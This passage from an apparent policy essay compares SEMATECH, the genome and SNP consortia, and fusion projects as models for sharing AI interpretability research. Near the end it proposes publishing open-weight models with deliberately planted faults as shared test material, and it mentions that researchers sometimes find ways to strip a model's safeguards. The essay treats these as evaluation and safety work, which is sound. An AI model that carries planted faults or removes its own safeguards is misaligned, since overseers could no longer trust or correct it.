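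Meanwhile, the United States has kept tightening its controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. A Chinese university that wanted to work with Americans on interpretability could still read their papers and download open-weight models, but it might have to provide its own computing hardware.

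## What happened elsewhere when shared research became worth money?

In chip manufacturing, genomics and nuclear fusion, competitors or rival states once shared research that later became valuable to private companies. Some of the work in each field then became private and some stayed shared. Any arrangement for keeping interpretability open would probably resemble something these fields have already tried.

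### SEMATECH

In the early 1980s Japanese chip makers took a large share of the market from American ones. Fourteen US companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, responded in 1987 by forming SEMATECH, a consortium to research chip manufacturing. Its budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would therefore have paid 5%, and one with $3 billion only 0.5%. Members also sent engineers to a shared site in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months.

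SEMATECH's members were meant to share manufacturing methods. The consortium did not design or sell chips, and members remained free to do their own research, but manufacturing methods also help determine whose chips are cheapest. According to the National Academies, William Spencer, who led SEMATECH in the 1990s, recalled an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet".

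SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget on a joint factory to demonstrate advanced production methods. It changed course in 1989, and there are two accounts of why. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, say the main reason was that the companies didn't want to show one another the production processes their success depended on. *Federal Research* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, cites an internal study that found members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Both may be right. After the change, SEMATECH began paying suppliers to improve the equipment its members bought, and by 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research.

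| Kind of work | Treatment after the change |
|---|---|
| A member's chip designs and most valuable production processes | Private |
| New or better manufacturing equipment | Jointly funded, though the supplier usually owned the resulting intellectual property |
| Methods for testing and comparing equipment | Shared among members |

Suppliers also worried about leaks, so most of the equipment projects took place at their own sites. Members still shared more than the engineer's instructions would suggest. GAO reports that many members found they had been protecting similar trade secrets. Similarly, three AI developers later arrived separately at the same combination of probes and language models.

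SEMATECH also had to give companies a reason to pay dues. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with its money had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. But the suppliers needed customers around the world, so in 1991 SEMATECH replaced the wait with a right for members to order first. Non-members, including Japanese chip makers, could then buy the same equipment soon after members did, without paying dues.

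LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing processes for more advanced chips to funding equipment companies. That shift had made sharing acceptable to most members, but it removed what these three wanted from SEMATECH.

It is hard to say how much the research helped. Irwin and Klenow estimate that members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year in total, and conclude that SEMATECH mostly saved them from duplicating one another's work. Their sample of 71 companies included only six members. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, object that spending can also fall when companies jointly fund research that benefits the whole industry. As better evidence that members valued the consortium, they point out that the companies contributed more after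 the federal subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before.

Until the mid-1990s only US-owned companies could join SEMATECH. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese applicant, either Hitachi's American subsidiary (according to Irwin and Klenow) or NEC (according to Flamm and Wang). It became more open to foreign companies when the industry had to switch to larger silicon wafers, the discs that chips are cut from. Ham and colleagues put the cost of developing the new equipment at more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous switch. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier switch and found that going first wasn't worth the cost, so in 1995 SEMATECH set up a wafer project with 13 companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan.

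Ten Japanese companies formed a separate consortium, but both groups agreed to accept the same two systems for carrying wafers around a factory, down from ten. They could agree on a standard without joining the same organisation or seeing each other's research. When SEMATECH created a permanent international body in 1998, it still didn't invite Japanese companies, according to Semiconductor Digest.

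Admitting foreign companies made it harder for SEMATECH's members to agree on what to share. Motorola, which paid $20 million a year, soon gave notice that it would leave unless the research better matched its interests. Tech Monitor reports that Motorola blamed the new members for the change in priorities, and that SEMATECH was having trouble finding pre-competitive work. Goodall, a SEMATECH strategist quoted by Silicon Semiconductor, said the first challenge in managing a consortium was agreeing on what counted as pre-competitive. SEMATECH had to decide this again whenever its membership or the technology changed.

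### The human genome

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan met in Bermuda to agree on how to share the data. China joined the project about a year later. Under the main terms, described in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, laboratories would put raw data on the internet immediately, and nobody would get early access to it or seek patents on it. Laboratories were to release any stretch of at least 1,000 DNA letters, every day if possible. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, one aim was to stop the largest centres from gaining a privileged position.

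In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter broke away from the public genome project and founded Celera Genomics. He planned to finish four years before the public project, sell access to databases, and release data every three months instead of every day. When the public scientists objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts. The public project asked for more money and made a rough draft of the genome its priority.

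The duty to publish put the public side at a disadvantage. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, points out that a competitor that keeps its data secret will always know at least as much as one that publishes. If a university publishes part of a gene and a company privately holds the rest, only the company can complete the gene and try to patent it. Celera did use the public data. It could also promise to release the raw sequence eventually and still have something to sell, because its customers paid for earlier access, explanatory notes and software.

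Celera's exclusivity didn't last, because anyone with the right machines could sequence the same DNA. According to Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Celera held intellectual property on the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again. Even this short period of private control seems to have had lasting effects. Williams estimates that it reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20% to 30%. Some of that reduction could reflect which genes Celera reached first, but the result held up in several different comparisons.

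### Why drug companies paid for an open map

In April 1999, ten drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis and Bayer, joined the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to map SNPs, places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. SNPs can help researchers find genes involved in disease and predict how patients will respond to a drug. The SNP Consortium (1999) called its products "pre-competitive genomic databases". Each company would pay $3 million and the charity $14 million for academic laboratories to find 300,000 SNPs and map at least half of them within two years. Members would get the data at the same time as everyone else.

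The companies were competitors, and Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* notes that the agreement promised little direct or immediate profit for any of them. But without it, somebody else would own the map. The French company Genset expected to finish a private map of 60,000 SNPs by the end of 1999, according to BioWorld. California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME* cites a Washington Post report that the consortium aimed partly to stop companies such as Celera from patenting important genetic differences and locking out competitors.

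Some invented numbers show why this could be a good bargain. Suppose that a map would bring $100 million to a drug company that owned it exclusively, and would cost each of the other nine $15 million in lost ground. A company with a one-in-ten chance of becoming the owner can expect to lose $3.5 million on average:

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 15 = −3.5

If an open map is worth $10 million to each of the ten companies and costs each $3 million, each gains $7 million. A company would prefer to race for ownership of the map only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 19%. The most likely owners in 1999 were specialists such as Genset and Celera, so most drug companies' chances were probably close to zero. Eisenberg similarly observes that the companies praising the public domain were often those behind in the race.

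She gives two further reasons. Drug companies earn money from drugs, so they gain if university scientists can do the early research cheaply and quickly. The members also hoped that regulators would more readily approve a genetic test based on public markers, because other scientists could check those markers.

The consortium delayed publishing its discoveries. It filed patent applications to establish the date of each discovery, finished mapping the SNPs, and then converted the applications into public notices that gave up the right to a patent. The early dates prevented others from patenting the same SNPs in the meantime. The delay also stopped rivals from adding the new SNPs to their private collections, but it made university researchers wait too.

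### Fusion

Fusion research is the closest parallel to interpretability because states that considered each other military enemies have cooperated on it. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. American, British and Soviet scientists first studied it in secret, but in 1958 their governments made much of this research public at a United Nations conference in Geneva. By then the scientists knew that a working power plant was a long way off, so there was less to gain from secrecy.

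Ten years later, Soviet scientists reported surprisingly high temperatures in the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold very hot gas. Many Western scientists were sceptical. In 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the temperature and confirmed the result. Laboratories around the world soon began building tokamaks. Foreign experts investigating an AI incident would similarly need to be able to take measurements with their own equipment.

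ITER, a very large tokamak under construction in southern France, grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They mostly contribute components instead of money, so companies in each region learn to make difficult parts. They license the intellectual property the project generates to one another, without royalties, for publicly funded fusion research. Russia has remained a member and kept delivering parts since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

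Bucknall and colleagues cite the fusion project ITER as a case of rivals pooling costs that no single state could easily bear, but they note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private startups are on track to outpace it. The claim about startups is still a forecast, because no company has yet built a fusion power plant.

Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025. One of the best funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. In 2020, its scientists and their academic partners published the physics behind its planned reactor in peer-reviewed papers. A competitor can learn a lot from these papers, but probably not how to make the reactor's magnets cheaply and reliably. Goodfire similarly publishes findings but keeps its platform private.

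Governments have also begun to compete more openly. In July 2025 China launched a state-owned fusion company with capital of 15 billion yuan, about $2 billion. Yet that November the Chinese Academy of Sciences invited foreign scientists to join research on a new tokamak in Hefei. ITER has started to share its experience with private companies, which don't have to share their own in return. These companies can combine everything public with whatever they keep to themselves, as Celera could.

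Private money hasn't ended the exchange of fusion research between rival states. It is hard to measure how much it has reduced publication, because nobody outside a company knows what the company has left unpublished. The greater risk may be that cooperation becomes less important. ITER's rules cover work for ITER, so if companies build better reactors first, the most useful knowledge will be outside those rules.

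### Would these arrangements suit interpretability?

Interpretability differs from all three fields in who can study the object of the research and in how long a shared result lasts.

| Field | Object of study | Who can study it | How long a shared result stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | Equipment that suppliers sell to many companies | Any buyer | Several years |
| Genomics | Human DNA | Anyone with a sequencing machine | Decades |
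| Fusion | Hot gas and the machines that hold it | Anyone who can build a machine or join a project | Often decades |
| Interpretability | A particular AI model | Anyone for an open-weight model, but only the developer and its guests for a closed one | Often only months for a dictionary or probe, longer for a method |

A defined boundary, like SEMATECH's, would be the easiest arrangement to copy. AI developers could share methods, ways of testing them and results on open-weight models, while keeping everything about their closed models private. Scientists from rival states could work on the shared research without seeing anyone's product. But LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left SEMATECH over a boundary like this one. Developers most want to know about their own largest models, and they will lose interest in the shared research if its methods don't work on those models.

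SEMATECH's focus on suppliers would be harder to copy. Chip makers bought their equipment from other companies, so they could all pay to improve it without giving up a product of their own. But large AI developers build many of their own interpretability tools. A consortium could still pay Goodfire or a nonprofit to develop software for collecting activations, and let the supplier keep the intellectual property. If the US government contributed, it might insist on American members, as it effectively did with SEMATECH. The SNP Consortium had members from several countries, and since it gave its results to everyone, it had little reason to exclude foreigners.

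The SNP Consortium's approach, in which companies jointly pay for an open resource, would be affordable for interpretability research. On the earlier estimate, training large dictionaries for every layer of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $7 million. Ten organisations could pay $700,000 each, less than a quarter of what each drug company paid. But because models change much more than human DNA does, the group might have to keep training new dictionaries. If it did so twice a year, each organisation would pay $1.4 million annually for as long as the project lasted, which is still a small expense for a large company.

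It is harder to say who would want to pay. The drug companies needed the map and had little chance of owning it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might each think it had a one-in-three chance of developing the best interpretability tools, and with the invented numbers above, each would then prefer the race. They also can't use a dictionary for an open-weight model on their own closed models. More likely members are Goodfire's natural customers, such as Rakuten and the providers that host Kimi K3. Chinese developers that release their weights might also join, because better free tools would make their models more attractive. A charity or government might have to start the fund, as Wellcome did when it provided nearly a third of the SNP Consortium's budget.

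Such a group might do better to pay for test material than for dictionaries. It could publish open-weight models with deliberately planted faults, along with labelled examples of the resulting behaviour. Developers could then compare new methods on the same faults, and customers could check a seller's claims. Publishing this material would help because people trust a test more if outsiders can examine it, which is why drug companies expected public markers to help with regulators. The group would have to leave out examples that taught readers to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons.

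A duty to publish worked in genomics because funders could impose it and every laboratory was reading much the same DNA. Interpretability funders could impose it just as easily on research into open-weight models. A fixed deadline would be safer than daily release, since researchers sometimes find ways to remove a model's safeguards and need time to consider the risks. For closed models, the duty would depend on the developer's consent, as it does in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research.

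Genomics also had a remedy for secrecy that interpretability lacks. When Celera kept a gene private, the public project could sequence the gene again. A university can't repeat Anthropic's work on Claude, however much it spends. Publishing first can stop a rival from patenting a method, which was part of the SNP Consortium's plan, but it can't stop a rival from keeping its dictionaries secret. It may even help that rival, which can add the published work to its own.

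Because the tools age so quickly, any agreement would need much shorter terms than SEMATECH's. SEMATECH at first gave its members a one-year head start and required two years' notice from companies that wanted to leave. Goodfire retired Ember's steering interface, or announced that it would, about 14 months after launching it. A one-year head start would have covered most of the interface's life, so outsiders would have received it when it was nearly obsolete.

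Rapid ageing also means that a developer gives up little by releasing the dictionary for a model it no longer sells, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. Developers in several countries could agree to release these dictionaries a fixed time after they retire a model. They would also have to release the old model's weights, and some would refuse if the weights revealed too much about how they train new models.
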